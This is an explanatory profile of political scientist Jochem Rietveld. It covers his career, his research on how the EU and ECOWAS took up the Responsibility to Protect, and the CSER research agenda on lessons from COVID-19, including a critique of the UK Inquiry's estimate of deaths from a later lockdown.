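# Jochem Rietveld on pandemic response, global catastrophic risk and the duty to protect populations

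## Who Jochem Rietveld is and what he has published

Jochem Rietveld is a political scientist who studies how institutions respond to mass atrocities and pandemics. He wrote a book on the Responsibility to Protect (R2P), the principle that states must protect their populations from genocide and other mass atrocities, and that other states should act when a government manifestly fails to do so. UN member states adopted the principle in 2005, and the book examines how the European Union and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) responded to it. At the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he was first author of a research agenda on what the world could learn from its handling of COVID-19. His known publications do not include studies of how individuals judge human extinction or the interests of future generations.

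### Education and career

Rietveld earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Leiden University in 2012. In 2014 he earned a master's in international relations and diplomacy from Leiden together with the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch foreign affairs think tank. He was a teaching assistant at Leiden for some years, leading first- and second-year seminars on subjects such as international security and comparative politics. His profile at GEM-STONES, the European doctoral programme he entered next, also lists internships at Clingendael, at an association of history teachers and at the Dutch House of Representatives.

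GEM-STONES was an EU-funded research programme that ran from 2016 to 2020. Its central question, according to GIGA, a Hamburg research institute that hosted two of its doctoral researchers, was whether the growing number of international institutions strengthens or weakens the EU's capacity to deal with the rest of the world. The programme took on 15 doctoral candidates, each with supervisors at two universities, and successful candidates would receive a double degree, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. Rietveld's universities were LUISS Guido Carli in Rome and the University of Warwick. He was scheduled to be at LUISS from November 2016, at Warwick from September 2017, at the Istituto Affari Internazionali (a think tank in Rome) for six months from September 2018, and then at LUISS again until October 2019. The thesis took longer than planned,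 and he was still completing it in March 2020. He taught at both Warwick and Leiden.

He explained his move from studying atrocities to studying pandemics in CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), a short written interview. He had finished his doctorate in the middle of the pandemic and wanted to help people understand an event that had taken so many lives. He also had some background in global health, because he had analysed the international response to antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes become able to survive the drugs used against them. He said that both problems involved many kinds of institution, but that COVID-19 was already doing harm while resistance was more of a looming danger. He did not say when or for whom he analysed the response to resistance, and none of his known publications is about it.

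It is uncertain when he joined CSER, but it was probably between March 2020 and September 2021. In the interview, published on 10 September 2021, he said he had worked on the COVID-19 project for "close to two years". Taken literally, that means he started in late 2019, when the virus had barely come to light and he had a thesis to finish. He could have worked on the project for about eighteen months at most, unless he began at Cambridge while still a doctoral candidate. The interview page is also a poor source for dates because it calls him a research assistant in one line and a research associate in another.

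He has probably left CSER, but it is also unclear when he left, or where he works now. In 2022 he spoke as a member of CSER's staff at the centre's own conference, on a panel about the lessons of past disasters. The other panellists covered Fukushima and AIDS, according to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022*. The last dated text with his CSER affiliation is the revised research agenda, from 3 January 2024, but this is weak evidence of where he was in 2024, since authors often leave their affiliation unchanged when they revise a paper. CSER's undated profile of him is now in the past tense (he "worked on" the COVID-19 project) and names no later post. A nearly identical profile at CSaP, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, still places him at CSER in the present tense, but it is also undated, and his name is missing from the list of members in CSaP's *Centre for the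 Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*.

### Publications

Four texts are certainly his or partly his, and three of the four concern R2P.

The earliest is a three-page policy brief from March 2020, written for a GEM-STONES series aimed at people outside universities. In *The EU and the Responsibility to Protect*, Rietveld (2020) argued that the EU at first did little more than endorse the principle in public, and only later began to build it into its own offices and procedures. The brief ends with three recommendations to the EU. It draws on other scholars' published work, with no interviews or data of his own, and is useful as a short statement of a position he later developed.

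Rietveld developed this work in his book *Regional Approaches to the Responsibility to Protect*, published by Routledge. He examined how far the EU and ECOWAS had built the responsibility to protect (R2P) into their rules, institutions and actions. He interviewed people connected with both organisations and used process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a case by following the evidence for each step between cause and outcome. The book covers the same two organisations as his doctoral thesis, "The EU and ECOWAS: leading the way in R2P?", and the title of the book's chapter on the EU repeats the subtitle of the 2020 brief. The thesis plan also included a study of how each organisation promoted its own understanding of R2P to other regions and an analysis of the language officials used. Neither appears in Routledge's description of the book. Routledge's page gives no publication date,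 but it describes him as a research associate at CSER, so the book came out after he moved to Cambridge.

Rietveld then wrote a short essay, *West Africa and ECOWAS*, for the European Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (ECR2P) at the University of Leeds. It belongs to a blog series through which the centre makes academic research available to the public. The essay presents one finding from what he called his "recently published" book, that West African leaders and practices had helped to create R2P. It is also undated. Because the essay summarises the book, it is not independent support for the book's claim.

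The fourth text is the research agenda, first published in the journal *F1000Research* in 2022 and revised in January 2024. In *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues (2024) set out a plan for finding the decisions, and failures to decide, that most changed the course of the pandemic. "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk. Much of the revised text, including its death toll, still describes the situation in March 2022.

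The research agenda consists largely of questions for later work, with provisional answers from published sources and a first round of interviews, at least one of which Rietveld conducted. The authors rate their own knowledge of each topic, sometimes as "limited", and invite other people to fill the gaps. They report no dataset. Their claim that an early chance to contain the virus was missed is a preliminary judgement that the project was supposed to test.

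The paper also has five authors, all at CSER: Rietveld, Tom Hobson, Shahar Avin, Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani. Its claims belong to all five, and nothing in it shows which parts are Rietveld's. One database record wrongly lists the two peer reviewers, Ortwin Renn and Stephen Hanney, as authors. A library catalogue lists Mani first, so the article can appear as Mani, Hobson and colleagues (2024), *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*. The catalogue entry also records that both reviewers approved the revised version.

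There may be a fifth text. His GEM-STONES profile lists a piece on process tracing for an Oxford University Press methods textbook, dated 2020. The COVID-19 agenda cites another author's entry on counterfactuals in a 2021 Oxford handbook of social science methods, which could be the same book under its final title. It is unconfirmed whether Rietveld's piece is in it.

The 2021 interview matters, though it is hardly a scholarly publication, because in it Rietveld speaks for himself about climate change, biodiversity loss and, in one sentence, AI.

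In his writing on both atrocities and COVID-19, Rietveld is interested in the gap between what institutions know or profess and what they do. The 2020 brief examines whether the EU acted on a principle it had praised for years. In the agenda, Rietveld and colleagues observe that researchers had long published sound advice on governance, communication and preparedness, and that the pandemic exposed how little of it had been put into practice. Readers who come to his work from the study of existential risk can expect questions about who had the information, who had the authority, and why institutions did or did not act.

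### CSER and the risks it studies

CSER was founded in 2012 by Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. They wanted to direct a small part of the university's intellectual resources to securing humanity's long-term future. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. According to CSER's *About us* page, the staff work on biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence and the management of extreme technological risk in general, and they collaborate with policymakers and industry to try to turn that work into prevention. The centre now belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023.

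The centre's stated aim is to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". Avin, Sundaram and colleagues used almost the same words in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, their written evidence to the UK Parliament, which describes a centre that studies and mitigates risks of extinction or collapse. Three of them were Rietveld's co-authors on the agenda. Including collapse makes the remit wider than the centre's name suggests.

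The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His definition, quoted in an essay on the pandemic in the online journal Triple Ampersand (2020), covers risks that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development. A catastrophe can therefore be existential even if many people survive it, provided that potential is never recovered. A collapse of civilisation followed by recovery some centuries later would be appalling and well within CSER's remit, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition. COVID-19 does not come close to meeting it.

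A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is, roughly, a risk of serious harm to people across the world. It is the looser of the two terms, and scholars disagree about how severe the harm must be. Rietveld and colleagues report that most definitions set a minimum number of deaths, somewhere in the millions or billions, while others also count economic loss or suffering. They conclude that COVID-19 is, depending on the definition, either too small to be a global catastrophe or just large enough to qualify.

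Whether the pandemic qualifies depends on the threshold and on which of the two death tolls they cite is used. As of March 2022, at least 6 million deaths had been registered, while an estimate from *The Economist* that tried to include unregistered deaths was close to 17 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. With a threshold of 10 million deaths (a number chosen here only for illustration), the pandemic would fall short on the official count but qualify on the estimate. With a threshold of 100 million it would fall short on both, and most of the field focuses on scenarios of that size or larger.

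The project's basic difficulty is that it belongs to a centre that studies extinction and collapse, but its evidence comes from an event that many of the centre's peers would not count as a global catastrophe. According to CSER's *Lessons from COVID-19* page, the project aims to "improve prevention and mitigation" of global catastrophic risks in general, which is a large step from one pandemic. Rietveld and colleagues do not dispute this, but reply that full-scale catastrophes are, fortunately, so rare that anyone who wants empirical evidence about them has to take it from smaller ones.

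## How regional organisations took up the duty to stop mass atrocities

Rietveld's claim that West Africans helped create R2P is easier to dispute than his account of how far the EU and ECOWAS acted on it. Both the claim and the account depend on what governments agreed at the UN World Summit in September 2005.

### The 2005 agreement and the failures behind it

The agreement takes up two paragraphs of the summit's outcome document. In the first, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states undertake to help it. In the second, states declare themselves prepared to act together, through the Security Council and "on a case-by-case basis", when peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities manifestly fail to protect their populations. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility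 to Protect* describes this as a political commitment based on states' existing legal obligations.

The responsibility to protect (R2P) was a response to two opposite failures in the 1990s. In 1994 other countries did not stop the genocide in Rwanda. In 1999 NATO intervened in Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation, which many critics saw as a breach of the ban on the use of force. The scholar Ramesh Thakur describes R2P as a balance between the indifference shown in Rwanda and the unilateral action taken in Kosovo. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, pressed governments on this dilemma in 1999 and 2000. He asked how they should respond to "a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica" if intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada's government set up an international commission to answer him, and the commission's report gave the principle its name at the end of 2001.

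States accepted a narrower version than the commission had proposed. Gichana (2021) explains in *Sub-regional organisations and the responsibility to protect* that the commission's concept also covered situations such as state collapse and left room for regional organisations to intervene first and seek the Security Council's approval afterwards. The 2005 text covers only the four crimes and leaves the authorisation of force to the Council.

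### What it means to internalise a norm

A norm is a shared standard of conduct, and an organisation internalises it by building it into its rules, institutions and actions. In *Is a European Practice of Mass Atrocity Prevention Emerging*, De Franco and Rodt (2015) define an internalised norm as one that people take for granted, whatever individual leaders and officials believe. Gichana applies a similarly demanding standard and concludes that R2P has not met it, because states invoke the principle so selectively. Rietveld, by contrast, planned in his doctoral research to look for degrees of internalisation. He also expected disputes over R2P's meaning to be part of its development, so a dispute over how to apply it would not in itself show that an organisation had rejected it.

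De Franco and Rodt distinguish three ways of putting a norm into practice, which help to sort Rietveld's evidence. An organisation can do a lot of one and almost none of another. Programmatic implementation consists of speeches and strategy documents, bureaucratic implementation changes offices and procedures, and operational implementation changes policies and the use of resources.

Rietveld used process tracing to connect a norm with these changes. This method depends on working out what evidence each step in the causal chain would have left behind. Some evidence is necessary for an explanation to hold but does little to prove it, and methodologists call checking for it a hoop test. For example, a treaty that supposedly inspired another must be the older of the two. A drafter's note saying that a clause came from the earlier treaty would be much stronger evidence, which methodologists call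 a smoking gun. The researcher must also ask whether a rival explanation would have left the same evidence.

The book applies this approach in seven case studies, which cover each organisation's institutions and programmes and its conduct in crises, including Libya in 2011 and Mali in 2012. Rietveld also traces how both organisations have treated sovereignty, security and human rights since their founding. The comparison is a little uneven because the EU has mostly applied R2P to countries outside its borders, while ECOWAS gave itself the power to intervene in its own member states, which requires governments to accept much greater limits on their sovereignty.

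### The EU's move from endorsement to policy

The EU soon became one of R2P's most important advocates at the UN, as Rietveld noted in his 2020 brief. In its own policy, it treated atrocity prevention as part of general conflict prevention, which made the warning signs specific to atrocities harder to detect. During the violence that followed Kenya's election in December 2007, EU observers refused to endorse a vote they considered flawed, but the EU otherwise played little part in what came to be seen as an early success for R2P.

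EU members shared an approach early in the 2011 Libya crisis but divided when the debate turned to force. Germany abstained on Security Council Resolution 1973, which called for a no-fly zone, while France and the UK took part in the NATO mission that followed. Rietveld reads this as proof that R2P could divide the EU. The split clearly shows that, but it is weaker evidence of which members had internalised the norm. In 2005, states agreed only to decide on intervention case by case, so a government could accept R2P in full and still think this intervention unwise. A government could also have joined the mission for reasons other than R2P.

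In 2016 the EU became the first regional organisation to appoint an R2P focal point, a senior official who coordinates its work on the principle. It chose Christian Leffler, of its diplomatic service. In January 2017 the service set up a division called PRISM, whose work included conflict prevention, mediation and R2P. In January 2019 the service launched the Atrocity Prevention Toolkit, which gives staff long-term risk indicators, a list of signs that atrocities may be imminent, and guidance on how to respond through their existing work, such as political reporting and project design.

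Rietveld called the toolkit promising but left open whether EU delegations would use it. He was right to leave this open, because everything on his list up to that point is programmatic or bureaucratic. Answering the question would require checking whether delegations used the indicators in their reports, and whether any warning changed what the EU then funded or said.

Rietveld made three recommendations. The EU should keep working towards agreement among its members on R2P and its underlying ideas. It should make sure that both its headquarters and its delegations treat atrocity prevention as distinct from conflict prevention. And it should explore a prevention-focused "protection-agenda" for its own territory. The second recommendation is the most concrete, and the third is the boldest because the EU had carefully kept R2P out of internal politics. Rietveld did not say which institution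 should start work on the third.

Other scholars are, if anything, less impressed. Newman and Stefan (2020), in *Normative Power Europe*, interviewed practitioners in Brussels, New York and The Hague and found most EU endorsements of R2P between 2005 and 2013 "quite cursory or insubstantial". The EU's delegation in New York was much keener on R2P than officials in Brussels. For instance, it drafted a 2014 UN resolution that referred to North Korea's responsibility to protect its people. Newman and Stefan also warned that appointing a focal point did not in itself show that Europe had accepted R2P politically. De Franco, Meyer and Smith (2015), in *Living by example*, judged implementation slower and more limited than one would expect, and Schmidt (2019) thought the EU's conduct in humanitarian crises called the strength of its support into question.

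Rietveld agrees with these scholars in his brief partly because he relies on their work. He took most of his description of the toolkit from Newman and Stefan, and drew on De Franco, Meyer and Smith for his account of the early years. He could add evidence of his own from the interviews for the book.

### The case for West African origins

Rietveld's essay for the Leeds centre makes its argument about West Africa at three levels, starting with individuals. Annan was Ghanaian, and officials from the region told Rietveld in interviews that Annan could not have championed R2P if the wars in West Africa had not shaped him. Olusegun Obasanjo, a former president of Nigeria, was already calling for a new balance between sovereignty, security and human rights at the start of the 1990s.

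ECOWAS was mainly an economic body until civil war broke out in Liberia. In August 1990 a committee of its heads of state agreed to send ECOMOG, a force dominated by Nigerian troops, which later fought in Sierra Leone as well. Rietveld contrasts this with the EU's ineffectiveness in the former Yugoslavia in the same decade.

Finally, ECOWAS wrote new rules. Its *Revised Treaty of the Economic Community of West African States*, signed in 1993, made human rights and democracy fundamental principles. The *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peace-Keeping and Security* of December 1999 went much further and let a council of nine member states order a military intervention, even against the wishes of the country concerned. The council needs a quorum of six and decides by two-thirds of those present, so as few as four governments could authorise an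 intervention. The *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) set out the standards that members had to meet.

In Rietveld's account, these practices and texts helped to inspire both R2P and the founding treaty of the African Union (AU), its Constitutive Act (2000). African leaders adopted the Act at Lomé in July 2000, and it entered into force in May 2001. Rietveld instead dates it to 2002, which would put all three ECOWAS texts before it.

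| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1990 | ECOWAS leaders agree to send ECOMOG to Liberia |
| July 1993 | Revised ECOWAS Treaty |
| October 1998 | ECOWAS leaders adopt the framework for their security mechanism |
| September 1999 | African leaders decide to found the AU; Annan challenges the UN General Assembly on intervention |
| December 1999 | ECOWAS protocol on the security mechanism |
| July 2000 | African leaders adopt the AU's Constitutive Act |
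| End of 2001 | Commission's report on R2P; ECOWAS protocol on democracy (21 December) |
| September 2005 | UN World Summit endorses R2P |

The 2001 protocol came seventeen months after the Act, so it fails the hoop test. It also came too late to shape the commission's report, though it could still have influenced the 2005 negotiations. The 1999 protocol passes the test because it came seven months before the Act. But it came three months after Annan's first challenge, so if West Africa had shaped his thinking by then, it did so through the wars, the ECOMOG missions and the earlier texts.

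### Influence or parallel development

The order of the dates is consistent with two explanations. The AU and the UN may have learned from ECOWAS, or all three may have been reacting to the same events, above all Rwanda, and would have arrived at similar rules anyway. Gichana describes how the genocide shocked the AU's predecessor into acknowledging Africa's own responsibility to protect its citizens, an account that does not depend on a West African model.

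ECOWAS's influence on the AU is fairly plausible. Every ECOWAS state was among the 53 countries named in the AU's Act, so these governments were party to both agreements, and both were signed in Lomé. Hartmann and Striebinger (2015) write in *Writing the Script* that the AU followed ECOWAS's lead with similar but not identical instruments, and Gichana cites other scholars who argue that ECOWAS inspired the AU.

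The wording gives Rietveld less support. Article 4 of the African Union's Act allows intervention for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, which are three of the four crimes in the 2005 text. The ECOWAS protocol has broader triggers, including a looming humanitarian disaster, massive violations of human rights and the overthrow of an elected government. R2P's triggers look more like the AU's than like ECOWAS's. The commission's idea of approval after the fact resembles what happened in Sierra Leone, where the Security Council authorised the intervention only in April 1998, after it had begun. States dropped that idea in 2005, so if it came from Sierra Leone, they removed one of the most West African parts of the concept.

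Drafting records could settle much of this, for example by showing that negotiators cited the ECOWAS protocol or that an early draft of the Act borrowed its language. Such records may be hard to find, since Hartmann and Striebinger report a general lack of data even on how ECOWAS reached its own 1999 decision. The interviews about Annan cannot fill the gap, because officials from the region have an obvious reason to stress its importance and were making a claim about what he would otherwise have done. Annan's own examples in 2000 were Rwanda and Srebrenica, neither of which is in West Africa. The UN also credits Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat, with the idea of sovereignty as responsibility, on which the commission drew. His role strengthens the case for African origins, but not for West African ones in particular.

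West Africa was probably one of several sources of R2P, which is more credit than it usually receives, though the case that it influenced the AU is stronger than the case that it influenced the UN. According to Pison Hindawi's *Decolonizing the Responsibility to Protect* (2022), most of the critical literature presents R2P as a Western product. Stuenkel (2012) had objected before Rietveld did, writing that ECOWAS's contribution was "far greater than many analyses suggest", while noting that its rules set a somewhat lower bar for intervention than R2P does.

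### ECOWAS's own record

Hartmann and Striebinger describe the ECOMOG missions much less favourably than Rietveld's essay does. For Liberia, ECOWAS leaders relied on two defence protocols that clearly did not permit intervention in a member's internal affairs. The leaders argued that the war was not purely internal, because the rebels had prepared it from Côte d'Ivoire and refugees were crossing borders. In Sierra Leone, Nigerian troops acted against a military regime that had ousted President Tejan Kabbah. The Security Council had imposed sanctions but had not authorised force, and it was doubtful whether Kabbah, who no longer controlled much of the country, could still invite foreign troops. Critics raised similar legal problems over Kosovo.

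They also explain the 1999 protocol largely by political interest. Nigeria and other new democracies wanted to make their reforms harder to reverse, and Nigeria also wanted to preserve its ability to intervene. Autocratic governments signed to gain international legitimacy and expected that nobody would enforce the rules. The protocol could still have influenced R2P, since a text drafted for selfish reasons can serve as a model. But these motives make it harder to read the protocol as evidence that ECOWAS had internalised a duty to protect people from atrocities.

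The motives for intervening in Mali are hard to separate. Gichana treats the intervention as a model case of R2P, with national, regional and global bodies working together to protect people at risk. Hartmann and Striebinger list the 2012 ECOWAS deployment among the organisation's efforts to support pro-democratic forces after unconstitutional seizures of power. Both accounts can be right, but only the motive of protecting people at risk would count as internalising R2P.

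There appears to be no independent review of Rietveld's book. The publisher's page carries endorsements from Stefania Panebianco, a political scientist who has taught on a master's programme at LUISS, one of the universities that awarded Rietveld's doctorate, and Simon Adams, a former head of the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. Adams praises the book for showing how both organisations "have struggled to prevent atrocities". That is less favourable to ECOWAS than Rietveld's essay, in which he writes that it reinvented itself "in a resounding way".

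## How the COVID-19 agenda looks for the decisions that mattered

In his work on R2P, Rietveld traced what led two organisations to act or hold back. The COVID-19 agenda adds the harder question of what would have happened if governments and international bodies had chosen differently. Its five authors wanted to find the pandemic's "inflection points", the decisions, actions and failures to act that significantly changed its course.

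### From candidate decisions to counterfactuals

Rietveld and colleagues start by drawing up a list of candidate decisions from published literature and interviews with experts. For each decision, they ask who made it, in what circumstances and with what other options. They include the pandemic's "prehistory", so a budget cut years before the outbreak can count as much as a border closure during it.

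They then sort the candidates into four clusters. Preparedness covers the plans, exercises and stockpiles that existed before the outbreak. Early action runs from December 2019 to the summer or early autumn of 2020 and includes the attempts to contain the virus and the first lockdowns. The vaccine cluster covers development, purchase and distribution. The last cluster covers non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures other than vaccines and medicines, such as distancing and masks, but only once the virus was circulating widely. Britain's first lockdown therefore belongs under early action, even though it was an NPI.

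The agenda has four questions for each cluster. What information did experts and decision-makers have at the time? How did they decide, and could they have decided differently or sooner? Did they have the means to carry out the decision? How did they explain it to the public? These questions help to locate a failure, which matters because a government that ignored a known danger needs a different remedy from one that decided to trace every case but had no staff to do it.

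The last step is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The authors planned to use forecasting models, documents and expert judgement to compare the actual pandemic with plausible alternatives, looking at lives lost and at humanitarian and social harm. They suggest that other researchers either collect data systematically or use structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers.

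The agenda doesn't specify how large an effect a decision must have to count as an inflection point, or how to weigh deaths against other harms. Two teams could apply the method to the same events and produce different lists of inflection points.

### What the authors knew when they started

Rietveld and colleagues rated their own knowledge for each question in each cluster.

| Cluster | Information | Decision-making | Implementation | Communication |
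|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Moderate | High | Limited | High |
| Early action | Medium | Medium | Limited | Medium |
| Vaccines | High | Limited | Medium | High |
| NPIs | Medium | Medium | Moderate | Medium |

They do not define the scale, and "moderate" and "medium" seem to mean the same thing. Some of their high ratings look generous. For example, they give themselves "high" for communication about preparedness but cite only "preliminary information" that governments ran few campaigns to raise awareness of pandemic risk.

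The "limited" rating for implementing early action matters most, because showing that a government missed a chance requires showing that it could have taken it. The authors list what they would need to know, including whether countries could close their borders, trace contacts and support people in isolation. They also point out that lockdowns were especially hard for poorer countries where many people live on daily wages. Without those answers, researchers can easily build a counterfactual that assumes a government had powers it lacked.

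The gap is different for vaccine decisions, which were rated "limited." The authors could describe how quickly companies developed vaccines, but knew much less about how manufacturers chose which countries to supply first or why governments joined COVAX, the global sharing scheme. Those choices affected who received a vaccine and when, so they are obvious candidates for inflection points.

### British pandemic exercises as an example

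The British government had been warned of the risk of a pandemic. Its national risk register rated that risk as high, as CSER notes on its project page, and the government ran many exercises. A large one in 2016, Exercise Cygnus, revealed out-of-date protective equipment and too little intensive care capacity, according to a discussion paper by Posta (2026), *Insights from the UK COVID-19 Inquiry on Pandemic Lessons*. Britain had also rehearsed for coronaviruses, yet the government based its early response on influenza scenarios, which Rietveld and colleagues consider a missed opportunity.

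It is less clear how the government decided what to do with the results. The authors report that it did not carry out key recommendations, including those for stockpiles of protective equipment and better contact tracing, and suggest that politicians may have given preparedness too low a priority. That is plausible, and they cite similar neglect in the United States, where California sold off or destroyed ventilators and protective equipment built up under an earlier governor. But saying that preparedness was a low priority comes close to restating that nobody acted. A fuller answer would identify who turned down or postponed each recommendation, and what they spent the money on instead.

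One measure of implementation is the value of the influenza stockpile, which was an estimated £831 million in 2013 and fell by 40 per cent over six years. That would leave about £500 million. The fall suggests neglect, but it does not show how many masks or gowns were missing in 2020, because prices and the mix of goods can also change. On communication, the government did not publish the Cygnus report before the pandemic, so outsiders could not use its findings to press for action.

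Rietveld and colleagues do not estimate what a full stockpile or a better tracing system would have changed. Estimating the stockpile's effect would require knowing how many infections among health workers came from a lack of equipment. Tracing depends on testing, and Birch (2021) records in *Science and policy in extremis* that SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory body for emergencies, advised in February 2020 that mass testing would be unfeasible. Hiring more contact tracers might therefore have achieved little unless the government had also built laboratories.

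A Dutch exercise in 2019 suggests that governments may learn too little from their exercises even when they follow them up. The exercise focused on communication and on coordination between managers, and left little room for the hard choices of a real pandemic. One participant, a governor of several regional hospitals, later called it very useful but said that no one had thought an outbreak would ever happen.

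### The "lost months" of early 2020

The agenda's main preliminary finding is that January and February 2020 were "lost months", in which many governments waited and missed the chance to contain the virus. Rietveld and colleagues argue that China could have stopped outbound commercial flights sooner and that other states could have closed their borders. They question why the World Health Organization did not follow the precautionary principle, which here means assuming that a new pathogen spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise. They also fault the G7, the G20 and the UN for a lack of leadership.

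Some countries did better. Australia and New Zealand combined strict border controls with early tracing and lockdowns, and places with recent experience of SARS or Ebola tended to act quickly. The authors add that a good start did not guarantee good performance later.

Apart from the early interviews, much of the support for this comes from press reports and the Independent Panel, an international group that reviewed the response in 2021. The one interview cited by name, from March 2022, supports a comparison between the coronavirus and influenza and is not about the lost months.

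The finding's more modest claim, that governments could have used those weeks to slow the virus and prepare, is plausible. Its claim that they could have stopped the virus altogether is much harder to show, because that depends on how far it had already spread, how many carriers had no symptoms and how many countries would have had to act at once. The authors acknowledge that experts were unsure about symptomless spread at the time, but they do not estimate how likely containment was to succeed.

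Eight references in the revised version are numbered out of sequence, so the authors probably added them during revision. They include work on Australia and New Zealand, on an Australian research network set up in 2016 and on the Oxford team that had prepared for an unknown "disease X" before 2020. Others concern the governance of existential risk and risk communication, including a chapter by Renn, one of the two peer reviewers. Renn and the other reviewer, Hanney, probably wanted more examples of success and closer links to earlier scholarship, though some of the additions may have been the authors' own idea.

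### Hindsight and the limits of "what if"

CSER's project page raises the problem of separating what people knew at the time from what is visible only in hindsight. The agenda addresses this with its first question, which concerns the information available when each decision was made. Rietveld and colleagues also accept that "we cannot rerun history", quoting a methods textbook, but argue that a counterfactual is more credible when it is clear and plausible.

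The minutes of SAGE's meetings show how much depends on what counts as "plausible". SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, and until the end of February it mostly set out options without recommending one. On 5 March it supported isolating people with symptoms and their households, and shielding vulnerable people about two weeks later. A draft paper of 9 March favoured using only "a subset" of the measures being considered. According to Birch, the advisers feared that suppressing the virus completely in spring would lead to a disastrous second wave in autumn. They assumed, among other things, that no vaccine would arrive in time. SAGE changed its advice on 16 March, when it discussed new modelling papers, including one from Imperial College London.

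If British ministers had ordered a lockdown in February, they would have been well ahead of their scientific advisers. This does not excuse the delay, but the inflection point may have been the assumptions behind the advice rather than the date of the lockdown. Birch thinks SAGE's major mistake was to rely too heavily on one set of "reasonable worst-case" assumptions, and explicitly denies that it was a lack of precaution. Rietveld and colleagues, writing about the World Health Organization, put far more weight on precaution. Each could be right about the body they discuss, but the lessons differ, because a government that resolves to be more cautious next time may still plan around the wrong scenario.

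Some critics reject pandemic counterfactuals more broadly. A commentary on a Canadian modelling study, *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases*, points out that events can test a forecast, but nothing can show whether an account of what could have happened is right. It also faults the study for relying on a single model and not varying its key assumptions. This second criticism suggests a partial remedy, since researchers can check a model's assumptions and see whether the result holds when they change them. They have done this for one British decision.

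### The UK Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 deaths

In November 2025 the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reported on political decision-making after hearing 166 witnesses. Hallett summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Her report calls February 2020 "a lost month" (Social Care Today, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025) and finds that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month. This is good evidence for the agenda's finding in Britain's case, but it cannot settle what other countries could have done.

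The Inquiry also estimated that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the government had imposed the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier. The agenda called for this kind of estimate, but this one concerns a single week in March, so it does not measure the harm done by inaction in January and February.

The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They divided the population of each of seven English regions by age, with separate groups for care home residents and staff, and modelled how people moved from susceptible to infected and then to recovery, hospital or death. After fitting the model to data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies, they reran it with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600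 to 25,600 (95 per cent interval 15,900 to 38,400). If the 48,600 is held fixed, that interval implies about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided. Moving the lockdown a week later raised the estimate to 132,800.

A single week made such a difference because infections were growing exponentially. According to modelling that Birch cites, England had between 20,000 and 28,000 cumulative infections on 2 March and around 2 million three weeks later, so the total doubled roughly every three days.

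The estimate depends on several assumptions. The model treated each region's epidemic as independent and did not separately represent infections caught in hospital. The scenario also assumes that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer had died. The estimate covers only the first wave, and Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

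### Objections to the estimate

Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the figure but did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about timing. *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), a letter to the Inquiry, criticised the summary's claim that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. Humpherson had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson of Imperial College, one of the modellers, that in the scenario both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March came a week earlier.

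Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and that Hallett had relied on the evidence as a whole. His answer on the voluntary measures was weaker. He said that the published paper had not been clear about them and that the point did "not change the position". But it does change what the number means, because in the modelled history the government announces voluntary distancing on 9 March, the date of the SAGE draft that still favoured a subset of measures. Bringing forward the lockdown alone would probably have saved fewer lives.

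Wood and Wit (2021) made a more basic criticism of the model itself. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, they rebuilt the version that the Imperial team had released in 2020. In that version, transmission could change direction only on 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements, and moved in a straight line between them. They replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve and corrected the incubation period. They found that infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown, whereas Knock and colleagues had concluded that only full lockdowns reversed the growth. Wood and Wit saw "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates.

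They did not conclude that lockdowns had no effect. If they are right, the voluntary measures and people's own caution did more than the Imperial team thought, and introducing those measures sooner would still have saved lives. This fits the Inquiry's view that earlier restrictions might have made a full lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. The case for acting early is therefore better supported than either the case for locking down early or the figure of 23,000.

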